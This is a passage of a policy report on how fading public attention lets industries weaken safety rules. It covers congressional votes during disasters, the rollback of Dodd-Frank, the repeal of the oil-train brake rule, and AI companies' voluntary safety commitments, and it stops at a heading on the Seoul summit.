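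For each decision, the researchers estimated what the representative's constituents wanted. They identified people in the district who had donated to political campaigns, linked each donor to an industry or cause, and checked which side it had taken on the bill. They counted only cases in which more than 62.5% of these donors were on one side. Donors are wealthier than the average voter, but the estimates correlated strongly with Californian ballot results and with election surveys.

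They then added up the contributions that the representative had received over the previous two-year election cycle from interest groups that opposed the constituents' position. In 81% of cases there were none. They also identified votes held when an especially deadly natural disaster, accident, terrorist attack or mass shooting was dominating the news. They chose the days by the length of the first three stories on the evening news, which tends to grow when something major happens. They excluded bills related to the event, which left 63 votes on days of peak distraction.

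Representatives voted with their constituents 74% of the time overall. The main estimate compares votes by the same representative in the same year and also adjusts for anything about a bill that affects all representatives equally. In simplified form, it is:

Change in agreement with constituents = −(7.4 + 11.2 × S) × money

The change is measured in percentage points, and money is contributions from opposing groups in units of $10,000. S is 1 on a day of peak distraction and 0 on a day with ordinary news. An increase of one standard deviation in opposing money, about $11,000, is therefore associated with an increase in votes against constituents of 8.3 percentage points on an ordinary day and 20.8 points on a day of peak distraction.

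There was no such change for money from groups that agreed with the constituents, and distraction had no general effect on how often representatives followed their constituents. This fits the idea that representatives take advantage of low public attention only when donors and voters disagree. The researchers also randomly reassigned the distracted days 1,000 times, and no trial produced an effect as large as the real one.

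The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few representatives received very large contributions. When Balles and colleagues capped the highest 5% of values, the standard deviation fell to about $3,600 and the estimates changed considerably.

| More votes against constituents, in percentage points | Ordinary day | Day of peak distraction |
|---|---|---|
| About $11,000 more opposing money, main estimate | 8.3 | 20.8 |
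| About $3,600 more opposing money, largest values capped | 13.6 | 18.1 |

Distraction more than doubles the association between money and votes in the main estimate, but increases it by only a third with the cap.

Fear of losing the next election is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because retiring representatives reacted about as strongly as those seeking re-election. Balles and colleagues suggest that retiring members may still care about their reputation at home or face pressure from their party. They also found no overall effect on days of moderate distraction, such as two days after a terrorist attack.

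Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan's *Pandering in the Shadows* (2025) studied only natural disasters and found an effect in the same direction. According to the American Economic Association's *Under the cover of disaster* (2025), the study covered more than 1,500 bills considered between 2005 and 2017. Representatives supported their donors' positions about 80% of the time in the three days before a disaster and about 86% in the three days after it began, and then the rate returned to normal. During those same three days after the disaster began, television coverage of politics dropped and local newspapers mentioned individual representatives less.

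The six-point rise and the 12.5-point difference that Balles and colleagues found measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues measured agreement with donors whether or not constituents disagreed, while Balles and colleagues measured how voting against constituents varied with a particular sum of money. The two studies also use nearly the same sources on donations, bill positions and disasters, so they confirm each other less strongly than studies with separate datasets would.

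### What the disasters identify

Interest groups give money to politicians who already agree with them, so a representative who receives money from banks and votes with banks may have voted the same way without the money. Neither study solves this problem, so the 8.3-point figure is a correlation and does not show that donations changed any votes.

News coverage normally depends on what politicians are doing and how interesting a bill is, so it is hard to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the bill. Natural disasters help with this problem because their timing does not depend on the House calendar. *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress* (2018), an earlier version of the article by Kaplan and colleagues, shows that if the timing is as good as random, the change in the link between money and votes after a disaster is a causal effect of the disaster,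 even if the link itself is not causal. Attributing that change to reduced scrutiny requires a further assumption, which the drop in political news supports.

Kaplan and colleagues left out man-made events because these may change what interest groups want. After a mass shooting, for example, the gun lobby may change its position on a bill. Leaving out these events gives a cleaner test but fewer cases. Balles and colleagues kept them and tried to avoid the problem by removing bills on related subjects.

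The results have two possible explanations. Representatives may do favours for donors when the public is not paying attention, or they may follow their own convictions, which their donors happen to share. Public scrutiny restrains representatives in both cases, as Kaplan and colleagues note, but the difference matters for judging lobbying, because in the second case donations need not be the cause of their behaviour. The disaster studies are therefore compatible with the evidence from Ansolabehere and his co-authors that contributions seldom change votes.

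Party leaders also complicate the picture because they choose what the House votes on. Balles and colleagues found signs that leaders took advantage of disasters under divided government, when one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least one chamber of Congress. On days when disasters drew attention away from Congress, bills put about nine more majority-party members in conflict between donors who supported the bill and constituents who opposed it. Bills that leaders cleared for debate on those days were also 15 percentage points more likely to reach a final vote the same day. However, Kaplan and colleagues found no evidence that bills considered after a disaster were systematically different.

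If leaders select the bills, the votes after a disaster are no longer a random sample. When Balles and colleagues separated out seven votes that leaders had probably timed, the effect in the remaining votes was about the same size, so timing by leaders does not explain the whole result. Presidents may also use timing. Balles and colleagues cite research by Milena Djourelova and Ruben Durante, who found that presidents tend to sign unpopular executive orders just before predictable major news, again under divided government. AI policy has depended heavily on executive orders.

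### From days to years

Attention to an issue usually fades over months or years, while the distraction in these studies lasts for days. A representative can vote differently within a few days, but a company cannot do much new lobbying in that time. Over several years, it can draft amendments, hire former officials and fund research. A long decline in attention would therefore be more useful to companies than a short distraction.

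Opponents can also adapt. For example, a watchdog group that expects little news coverage can record votes and publish them before an election. Representatives may worry that a rival will find an old vote. Researchers therefore cannot estimate the effect of a five-year decline in public attention by multiplying the effect of a three-day one.

The kind of attention also differs, because a hurricane reduces coverage of all politics, whereas a fading issue loses attention to other issues. Research on specific bills is closer to the second situation. Balles and colleagues include in this group Matter and Stutzer's earlier study of two internet copyright bills, SOPA and PIPA, before and after the Internet Blackout of January 2012, when many websites shut down for a day in protest. They say such studies provide evidence that media attention affects the role of campaign money. But a bill's content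 may influence both how much attention it receives and how representatives vote, a problem that studies using disasters avoid.

Both disaster studies also cover only votes on whether to pass a bill. Dilution often happens earlier, in committee or through an amendment, and non-enforcement happens later, inside an agency. Kaplan and colleagues left out amendments because interest groups rarely take a public position on them. If money matters most at that stage, as Balles and colleagues consider possible, the studies understate its influence, but they provide no direct evidence on whether it does. They apply to a company's own safety framework only by analogy, since legislators don't vote on it.

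### Gun laws after mass shootings

More attention does not necessarily produce stricter rules. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin studied gun policy in all 50 states from 1990 to 2014, collecting more than 20,000 firearm bills and nearly 3,200 laws, some of which loosened restrictions. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced about 15% more firearm bills.

The effect on laws depended on which party was in control. After a shooting, Republican-controlled legislatures passed significantly more laws that loosened gun restrictions, while the researchers found no significant increase in laws that tightened them. Either party can present its policy as a response to a shooting, by arguing that fewer people should have guns or that more people should be able to defend themselves. The shooting makes legislators act on guns, but their party and voters influence what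 they do.

Culpepper's theory predicts that business loses disproportionate influence when the public cares about an issue, which is different from predicting stricter regulation. The gun lobby is unlike a typical industry lobby because many gun owners vote on the issue, so attention can mobilise them as well as their opponents. AI companies have no comparable group of committed voters, so they might find it harder to turn a burst of attention to their advantage.

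Public attention after a serious AI incident could lead to stronger or weaker safety rules. One legislator might propose mandatory testing, while another might propose a single federal standard that overrides stronger state laws. Both could say they were responding to public concern. Partisan positions on AI were also less settled in these years than positions on guns, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

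### Attention to AI from 2023 to 2026

It is plausible that AI companies benefited from fading public attention after 2023, but the evidence that attention fell is weak. The most direct test would be a survey that repeatedly asks people to name the most important problem facing their country, because they would have to choose between AI and everything else, as Culpepper's definition of salience requires. Counts of speeches, news stories and internet searches are less direct measures.

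Legislators have paid more attention to AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined speeches in 33 parliaments and found that AI's share of substantive speech rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. The share of AI debate connected to work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying these figures suggests that debate about AI and work grew from about 0.2% to about 0.6% of all substantive speech, accounting for roughly three-fifths of the increase in AI's share.

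These figures do not show what happened to public attention. Legislators may discuss a subject that few voters notice, and comparing 2023 with 2026 could miss a dip in between. The growth in debate about work also does not necessarily build support for safety commitments. A person who worries that AI will take their job may not follow a bill on testing for dangerous capabilities, and a legislator can respond to that worry without supporting the bill.

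*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that the share of Swiss news mentioning AI tripled over the period it examined, and that parliamentary interventions on the subject rose sharply. In its surveys, acceptance of AI was lower after the boom that followed ChatGPT than before it. Switzerland may not be typical of the United States, where most frontier developers are based, and a news story that mentions AI may be about a product or a company's share price rather than safety.

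Search data for the United States are difficult to interpret because interest in AI regulation may not follow interest in AI generally. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combined monthly Google searches for 20 AI-related terms into an index using principal component analysis, a method that finds patterns shared by many series. The main pattern explained 58.8% of the variation in the searches. A second, which explained 13.1%, separated the later surge in searches about generative AI and governance from earlier periods.

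As a check, the researchers compared the main index with the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but it used only three dates and could easily have arisen by chance. People also search for a chatbot because they want to use it, so a rise in such searches is little evidence of whether they would notice the repeal of a safety rule. Searches might also fall only because users have bookmarked the site.

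Polls measure support more directly, although they are also incomplete. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. The difference does not show a decline in support, because the two surveys sampled different groups.

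The YouGov result is evidence of broad concern in July 2023, but it cannot show that support remained steady. Respondents could also agree that something should be a global priority without supporting a particular law. The statement mentioned no drawbacks, such as higher prices or slower access to new products, so it did not test the third stage of Downs's cycle. Respondents also did not have to say whether AI mattered more to them than other issues when they voted. The exit polls of November 2026 measure voters' priorities more directly, but they cannot show what those priorities were in 2024 or 2025.

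The available figures thus provide no good evidence that attention to AI as a whole fell between 2023 and 2025. There is better evidence that the issue's salience is low. Even in 2026, AI took up less than 2% of substantive parliamentary speech. Quiet politics requires only that an issue matter little to voters compared with others, so AI could become more prominent in the news and still meet that condition.

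Some decisions about AI also get more attention than others. Many people may hear that a legislature is considering an AI bill without learning how it defines a safety incident or which models it covers. When the US Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, each senator's position was on the record. A committee can narrow the definition of a reportable incident without creating a record that voters can check as easily.

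## How rules made after a disaster were worn down: banks and railways

The banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis have a longer history than any AI rule. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent the insurer AIG $85 billion to keep it from defaulting. Congress then approved $700 billion to support the financial system. In July 2010 President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, an 848-page law intended to prevent another crisis. The banks it covered spent the following years trying to loosen it.

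### The regulatory sine curve

In 2012, when agencies were still writing most of the act's rules, Coffee predicted that it would lose much of its force. He called the pattern he expected the "regulatory sine curve", because regulation rises after a crash and then falls again. It has four steps:

1. After a crash, political entrepreneurs organise investors and win a reform law.
2. Regulators put the law into effect with growing hesitation.
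3. They enforce it weakly.
4. Legislators cut it back.

*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) traces the pattern of making rules after a crisis and then weakening them back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, after which the British Parliament banned joint-stock companies that had no royal charter. The ban lasted until railways needed to raise capital on a large scale. The US laws that followed the crash of 1929 stayed largely intact for about fifty years, whereas the retreat from Dodd-Frank began within a few years.

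Coffee gives several reasons why the rules were weakened so quickly. Most people do not understand rules against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure brings down others, so they do not see what they would lose without them. Almost everybody likes easy credit, which such rules restrict. The crisis also had no villain whose wrongdoing was clearly tied to the rules. After Bernard Madoff's fraud, nobody could have proposed repealing the regulation of mutual funds, but few voters care how large a bank should be before it faces closer supervision.

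The cycle can take anywhere from a few years to more than a century, so it can't be used to make precise predictions, which was also a weakness of Downs's theory. Party control is a rival explanation. Republicans, nearly all of whom had voted against Dodd-Frank, won the House less than four months after Obama signed it, so some of the retreat might have happened even if voters had kept watching. The individual provisions are a better test, because the record often shows who asked for a change and how they got it.

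### Rule-writing after the signing

Dodd-Frank left many decisions to federal agencies. By July 2014, they had finished just over half of the 398 rules it called for and had yet to propose nearly a quarter, according to figures from the law firm Davis Polk cited in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2014).

The Volcker rule, one of the most disputed of these rules, bars banks from proprietary trading (trading for their own profit) and limits their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Banks may still buy and sell securities to serve customers or hedge risks, so the rule's effect depends on how regulators distinguish these trades from proprietary trading.

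Agencies normally do not have to disclose whom they meet before proposing a rule, but five did so voluntarily for Dodd-Frank. *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec, 2013) uses their logs to count contacts about the Volcker rule from the act's signing to the proposal of October 2011.

| Who met the agencies | Meetings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Financial institutions | 351 | 78.2% |
| Law firms representing the industry | 35 | 7.8% |
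| Industry associations, lobbyists and policy advisers | 32 | 7.1% |
| Public interest, labour, research and advocacy groups | 19 | 4.2% |
| Paul Volcker, the rule's two Senate sponsors and their staffs | 12 | 2.7% |

The industry side accounted for 93.1% of the total, and JPMorgan Chase alone for 27 meetings. The total counts attendances, so one meeting can appear several times. For example, four of the five meetings recorded between public interest groups and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were a single meeting with four labour organisations.

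Hedge funds mostly asked for delays and narrow definitions, even though they compete with banks' trading desks and might have been expected to want a strict rule for their rivals. They did so because the rule also restricted banks' investments in their funds.

The public took part mainly by letter. A council of regulators received about 8,000 comments before it studied the Volcker Rule, and 91% were versions of one form letter from three advocacy groups. The 515 letters that individuals wrote themselves averaged 86 words and seldom said how the council should interpret the rule. The longest industry letter was 19,500 words long. *In record numbers, public citizens call for strong Volcker Rule*, written by Claypool and Naylor and published by Public Citizen, reports that more than 17,000 comments arrived after the formal proposal, over 15,700 of them through Public Citizen's own campaign.

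Krawiec measured access but did not test whether it changed the rule. Her figures fit Culpepper's account of quiet politics, since the regulators needed technical answers and got nearly all of them from the industry. The regulators issued the final text in December 2013 and gave banks until July 2015 to comply. Coffee attributes the delay to lobbying.

The rules on bankers' pay were never finalized. Section 956 of the act told six agencies to restrict bonuses that encourage dangerous risks. Their 2011 draft would have had each large bank's board decide which employees, apart from senior executives, could cause a serious loss and should be covered. The agencies did not adopt it. A tougher draft in 2016 would have made senior executives at the largest institutions wait four years for 60% of their incentive pay, but the agencies did not finish it before President Trump took office, and his administration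 shelved it. Some of the agencies proposed it again in 2024 without the Federal Reserve, but no final rule followed. Coffee considers this failure the most important defeat, and most of it happened under the Obama administration, which had championed the act.

### A repeal inside a spending bill

Congress made its first large cut in December 2014, to a provision known as the swaps push-out rule. Swaps are contracts whose payments depend on events such as a price change or a bond default. The rule would have stopped banks with federally insured deposits from dealing in some of the riskier kinds, although another company in the same banking group could still have done so.

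A 2013 House bill would have removed most of the rule. Citigroup's wording appeared in more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Mother Jones (2014), which published a draft by the bank's lobbyists. A House committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 6, and the full House passed it that October, but the Senate did not take it up.

The text returned a year later inside a bill that funded most of the federal government. The bill ran to 1,600 pages, and the House passed it by 219 votes to 206 on 11 December 2014, according to MapLight's *Representatives Voting for Dodd-Frank Rollback Receive Millions from Top Wall Street Banks* (2014). Four banks controlled more than 90% of the market in these swaps. Members could stop the change only by voting against the whole budget, when the government's existing funding was about to run out. Obama signed the bill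 five days after the vote.

The day before the House vote, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2014) published her speech against the change, in which she named Citigroup and the former officials who lobbied for the banks. Citigroup publicly defended the change. In a post quoted in American Banker's *Battle over Swaps Repeal Continues as TRIA Extension Falters*, the bank argued that moving swaps into less regulated companies was "likely to increase, not decrease, systemic risk".

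Citigroup's argument had some independent support. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had criticised the provision in 2010, and Crawford and Karpoff (2015), in *The Swaps Pushout Rule*, doubt that it would have prevented bailouts. They argue that if a giant bank failed, regulators would try to protect all its operating companies to avoid a panic, so it would hardly matter which company held the swaps. The rule also left out interest rate and currency swaps, which made up most of the big banks' portfolios.

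They think the banks mainly wanted to hold less capital, meaning funds that can absorb losses. A swap held in a broker-dealer, the part of a group that trades securities, required more capital than the same swap held in the bank. Citigroup also had another reason, because rating agencies rated its broker-dealer below its bank, which could require it to put up more collateral. Its four main rivals had no such gap between their companies' ratings. The public may therefore have lost some protection against losses, but less than the argument about bailouts suggested.

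Public attention came too late to save the push-out rule, but it made the industry's next change harder to win. Treasury & Risk's *Elizabeth Warren Gains Upper Hand on Dodd-Frank* (2015) reports that the vote on the rule provoked a revolt among Democrats, who then held up less controversial requests from regional banks.

### The $50 billion threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks had to hold more capital, keep more cash or easily sold assets, and undergo stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession. Regional banks wanted a higher threshold, among them Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), whose customers were mostly technology companies and their investors. In March 2015, when SVB had about $40 billion in assets and was growing quickly, its chief executive, Greg Becker, sent a Senate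 committee a statement in favour of raising the threshold. He argued that mid-sized banks like his posed no systemic risk.

Congress agreed three years later, in a law that Trump signed in May 2018. The law raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion. The Senate had passed it by 67 votes to 31, with 16 Democrats in favour.

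This is a mixed case under the three questions for telling erosion from revision. Protection fell, and the banks that would benefit had asked for the change. But they gave a reason that outsiders could check, and many outsiders accepted it. Coffee, who opposed most of the retreat, agreed that the $50 billion threshold was probably too low. Barney Frank, one of the act's two authors, thought so too, though by 2018 he sat on the board of Signature Bank, a New York bank close to the old threshold.

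Coffee objected that $250 billion might be too high. Countrywide, the largest US subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, would have fallen between the two thresholds, and stress tests might have exposed its condition earlier. About two dozen banks left the stricter regime. No public record shows that SVB's statement changed any votes, and many other banks had asked for the same thing.

SVB grew to more than $200 billion in assets by the end of 2021. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed two days later. The government guaranteed all deposits at both banks to stop the panic from spreading. It did so under an exception reserved for systemic risk, which Becker had said banks like his did not pose.

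In its April 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve blamed SVB's managers first and then its own supervisors, who had been slow to see the problems and to insist that the bank fix them. It also blamed the looser rules it wrote in 2019 to carry out the 2018 law, and a change in policy that had made supervisors less assertive. It estimated that under the earlier rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. The bank would have had to correct the shortfall or answer to its regulator.

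The evidence supports the conclusion that the looser rules removed several chances to catch SVB's problems early, but it does not prove that the old rules would have saved the bank. The 2018 law allowed the Federal Reserve to keep strict standards for a bank of SVB's size, so the decision to relax them was partly the Fed's own. The stress tests of the time mainly modelled a recession with falling interest rates, whereas SVB was hurt by rising ones. Michael Barr, who led the review, favoured tighter rules, and Randal Quarles, his predecessor as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, rejected its criticism of the 2019 changes.

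### What remained in 2026

Dodd-Frank is still law. Large banks still take stress tests, most standard swaps go through central clearing houses, and the Volcker rule applies to the largest banks. But the 2018 law exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker rule. In 2019 regulators stopped presuming that a position held for less than 60 days was proprietary trading, so banks no longer had to prove otherwise.

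After SVB collapsed in March 2023, Warren and other Democrats introduced a bill that month to restore the old threshold, but it did not pass. In July 2023 regulators proposed stricter capital rules for every bank with more than $100 billion in assets, but they dropped that version after the banks campaigned intensely against it.

The retreat resumed in 2025. That July, a budget law nearly halved the maximum funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank had created. Regulators also lowered a capital requirement for the biggest banks, effective April 2026, though that requirement dates from after the act. Donner and Taylor (2025), in *Dodd Frank 15 Years Later*, add that the bureau had dropped enforcement cases and that the government had made it harder to monitor large financial companies that are not banks. They write for Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition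 that campaigns for strict rules.

Enforcement, the third step of the curve, is harder to assess. Coffee cites a count in which the SEC brought 15 new cases against public companies in half a year, 67% fewer than a year earlier. The count covers a short period, and most such cases do not concern Dodd-Frank.

### Small groups that won, and Europe

Ziegler and Woolley (2016), in *After Dodd-Frank*, found an organised defence of the Dodd-Frank reforms, where Olson's theory predicts hardly any. They studied how agencies wrote the rules on derivatives (contracts such as swaps) and on risks to the financial system as a whole. Small advocacy groups kept attention on the reform's goals, supplied their own expertise and joined other supporters in what Ziegler and Woolley call a "stability alliance". By 2016 the alliance had kept the industry from dominating these rules as much as it had dominated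 earlier ones.

Their main example is Better Markets, a group that hedge fund manager Michael Masters helped found and fund in 2010. According to excerpts from the study that Better Markets (2021) itself collected, the group wrote detailed comments on proposed rules and backed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the main derivatives regulator, when industry associations sued it. A partner at a law firm serving the industry complained of a "tango" in which Better Markets asked for an even tougher rule and the commission quoted the group's letters as cover.

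One of the lawsuits challenged limits on speculators' holdings in commodities. The industry's lawyers answered the group's brief within a day, which suggests that they took it seriously. A federal court still struck down the limits in September 2012. The study also ended before the 2018 law, but it shows that a few specialists can do much of the work that millions of households cannot, at least while somebody pays them. Masters's role also fits Olson's theory, which allows for a single member who cares enough to bear much of the cost.

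Pagliari's *The Second Half* explains the strength of the derivatives rules differently. Interest groups disagreed about some of the rules, which gave regulators room to resist calls to weaken them. Without such disagreement, Congress was more likely to step in and limit what regulators could do. Krawiec's meeting logs fit this view, because financial firms were unusually united on the Volcker rule.

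Coffee found no comparable retreat in Europe by 2018. He suggested that the European Union is harder for lobbyists to win over because no single party can control it, so one election cannot reverse its policy. He also acknowledged that Europe might just be slower to retreat. The EU has since postponed new capital rules for banks' trading activities twice, to January 2027, largely because the United States had not adopted its own version. Postponement is milder than repeal, but it suggests that when one country retreats, competition can lead another to weaken its rules.

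### Whether crisis laws deserve to last

Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks erosion is a smaller problem than mistakes in the original laws, which are hard to remove. In her "iron law" of US financial regulation, she argues that Congress makes these mistakes because it acts in a crisis, when it knows little about the causes, and adopts proposals that already existed.

She takes examples from Dodd-Frank. The act did little about the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or about runs on lenders outside the banking system, both of which contributed to the crisis. It made firms that package mortgages into securities keep part of the risk, although many banks had got into trouble by holding such securities. It also required companies to report on their use of minerals from conflict zones, which had nothing to do with the crisis.

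Romano explains in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that legislators leave so much to agencies because they can then claim credit for acting and blame the agency if the policy fails. She notes that Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from a costly audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a law passed after an earlier crisis. She proposes a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it.

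Coffee and Romano thus disagree about the facts as well as the policy. Coffee argues that crisis laws are weakened over time, while Romano argues that they become hard to change. Each is partly right about Dodd-Frank, because most of its text has survived, as Romano would expect, but many of the rules meant to give it force have been changed or were never issued.

They also read missed deadlines differently. Romano acknowledges heavy lobbying, but she thinks an agency that cannot finish a rule within several years has probably been given a bad instruction, since agencies have good reason to avoid trouble with Congress. That reasoning is weak for the years after 2010, because the new House majority had opposed the act and warned regulators to be careful with the Volcker rule, so an agency could please it by moving slowly.

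Her criticism still matters because not every cut to a crisis law makes people less safe. Judging a particular case requires comparing the old rule with the new one, as the Federal Reserve did in its review of Silicon Valley Bank.

### Electronic brakes for oil trains

In July 2013 a runaway train carrying crude oil derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Several oil trains then derailed in the United States, and in May 2015 the US Department of Transportation issued new safety rules for trains that carry flammable liquids.

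One of them required electronically controlled pneumatic brakes. On an ordinary freight train, the brake signal is a change in air pressure that travels from car to car, so some cars slow down before others and those behind run into them. Electronic brakes act on every car at once. The requirement covered trains that had at least 70 loaded tank cars of flammable liquid and travelled faster than 30 miles an hour. It would have taken effect in 2021 for some of these trains and in May 2023 for the rest.

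The railway industry's trade group, the Association of American Railroads, opposed the requirement for electronic brakes as expensive and unproven. In December 2015, seven months after the rule appeared, Congress added a clause to a five-year transport funding law that ordered new tests and a new comparison of costs and benefits. If the costs exceeded the benefits, the Department of Transportation had to repeal the requirement. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the tests in 2017 and could not say conclusively whether electronic brakes performed better in an emergency than the alternatives.

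The department then cut its estimate of the benefits, partly because it expected fewer oil trains, and repealed the requirement in September 2018. Three months later the Associated Press reported that the calculation had left out up to $117 million in avoided damage. The department admitted the error but said costs would still exceed benefits.

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Thirty-eight cars left the track, some carrying hazardous chemicals, and a fire broke out. Three days later, officials who feared an explosion had the vinyl chloride in five cars drained and burned, which sent a black cloud over the town. Many commentators blamed the repeal of the brake rule.

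The electronic brake rule would not have applied to this train. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, pointed out that the train carried mixed freight, with only three cars of flammable liquid in the category that the rule covered. No brakes would have prevented the first failure, an overheated wheel bearing. Electronic brakes might have reduced the number of cars that piled up, but only a much broader rule would have required them on this train.

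Another part of the 2015 rules, which survived the repeal, had more bearing on the accident. It phases out the use of the DOT-111, an older, weaker type of tank car, for flammable liquids by 2029. Cars of this type broke open at East Palestine, so critics should have watched the slow deadline for replacing them. The safety board's final report in June 2024 called for faster replacement.

In March 2023 Ohio's two senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican J. D. Vance, introduced the Railway Safety Act. It proposed more sensors to detect hot bearings, crews of at least two people and higher fines. The railways' association opposed the crew requirement. A Senate committee approved the bill in May 2023 by 16 votes to 11, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, shortly before Vance became vice president.

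### Where, how visibly and how late

| Change | Where it was made | Visibility | Time since the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay rules shelved | Six federal agencies | No vote | More than eight years |
| Most of the swaps push-out rule repealed | Clause in a government funding law | No separate vote in 2014, but a public dispute just before passage | Six years and three months |
| Bank threshold raised | Separate banking law | Recorded votes on the bill in both houses | Nine years and eight months |
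| Brake requirement repealed | Clause in a transport law, then an agency decision | No separate vote on the repeal | Five years and two months |

In three of the four cases, legislators never had to defend the change in a vote of its own. The exception, the change to the bank threshold, was probably the most consequential of the four. It passed openly with support from both parties. But few voters will check how their representatives voted on the size at which a bank must take a stress test, so an open procedure is a weaker safeguard than it appears when the subject is technical.

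All four changes came at least five years after the disaster, which fits the idea that firms benefit as public memory fades. But the lobbying began much earlier. Banks were meeting regulators within weeks of Dodd-Frank's signing, and Congress ordered the review of the brake rule the same year the rule appeared. These are also well-known cases of rules being weakened, so they cannot show how often that happens to safety rules.

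Both industries returned to the news in 2023, after a new rail disaster in February and a new banking disaster in March. Congress did not restore the old bank threshold, and the full Senate never voted on the rail bill. The obstacles that make an existing law hard to repeal now protected the weaker rules, and public attention moved on before anyone could assemble a majority to change them.

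## Companies' own safety promises and how they change

An AI company can usually loosen its own safety policy with the approval of only its managers and board, whereas banks and railways needed Congress or a federal agency to loosen the rules that bound them. How likely an AI company is to loosen its policy depends partly on why it made the promise.

### Why firms promise

A firm may restrain itself to prevent legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), using pollution as their example. Firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organising for a law, and if they do, both sides lobby over how strict the law will be. Firms do best by cleaning up just enough that consumers no longer find a campaign worth its cost.

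The households in the earlier worked example illustrate a simplified version. A safety rule would bring them benefits of B = $2 billion a year. Suppose organising would cost them K = $500 million and would certainly win the rule. If the AI firms voluntarily provide benefits of B − K, or $1.5 billion, the households gain nothing by organising. If public attention fades and K rises to $1.5 billion, the firms need to provide only $500 million to prevent organising, and nothing once K reaches $2 billion.

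Maxwell and his co-authors tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They took high membership in conservation groups as a sign that regulation was more likely, and found that releases fell more where membership was higher. The measure is indirect, since firms in those places may also have had customers who cared more about the environment. They also showed that self-regulation can leave both sides better off, because neither has to pay for a political fight.

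Cutting pollution often means buying equipment, which a firm will not remove just because a law is no longer likely. An AI company can reverse a safety policy more easily, so the model implies that the company's promises are most at risk when a law becomes less likely.

Safety promises may also do little to change companies' behaviour while they last. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that the US chemical industry's trade association adopted after the 1984 gas disaster in Bhopal, India. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than firms outside the programme. Responsible Care had no explicit penalties for neglecting the codes, so a firm could benefit from the programme's reputation without following them.

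Even a weak promise can reduce demand for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran survey experiments on voters, activists and government officials. All three groups were less inclined to seek strict environmental regulation after learning that companies had taken modest voluntary steps. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, which suggests that a joint pledge protects firms from regulation better than one company's policy does. The experiments measured what people said they would support and did not track any real bill.

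Some firms say they make safety promises to encourage laws rather than prevent them. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped its Responsible Scaling Policy would lead rivals to adopt similar policies and would eventually inform AI laws. But a promise made for either reason loses value when no law is expected, so the timing of a withdrawal then does not show which motive the company had.

### The White House commitments of 2023

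In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers attack their models to find dangerous flaws, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

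The White House did not set up any way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using the companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company passed an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

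The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, but its own company scores are too low for that.)

A company can score low without having broken a commitment. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and fully disclosing security measures could help thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. High scores can also be misleading. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of them had no models that produce either and passed several indicators automatically.

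The study found that nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think the gap arose because the commitments matched what the first group was already doing. The study describes one moment, so it cannot show whether compliance rose or fell after 2023. It also cannot show how much the companies would have done without the pledge.

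### From the Seoul summit to safety frameworks

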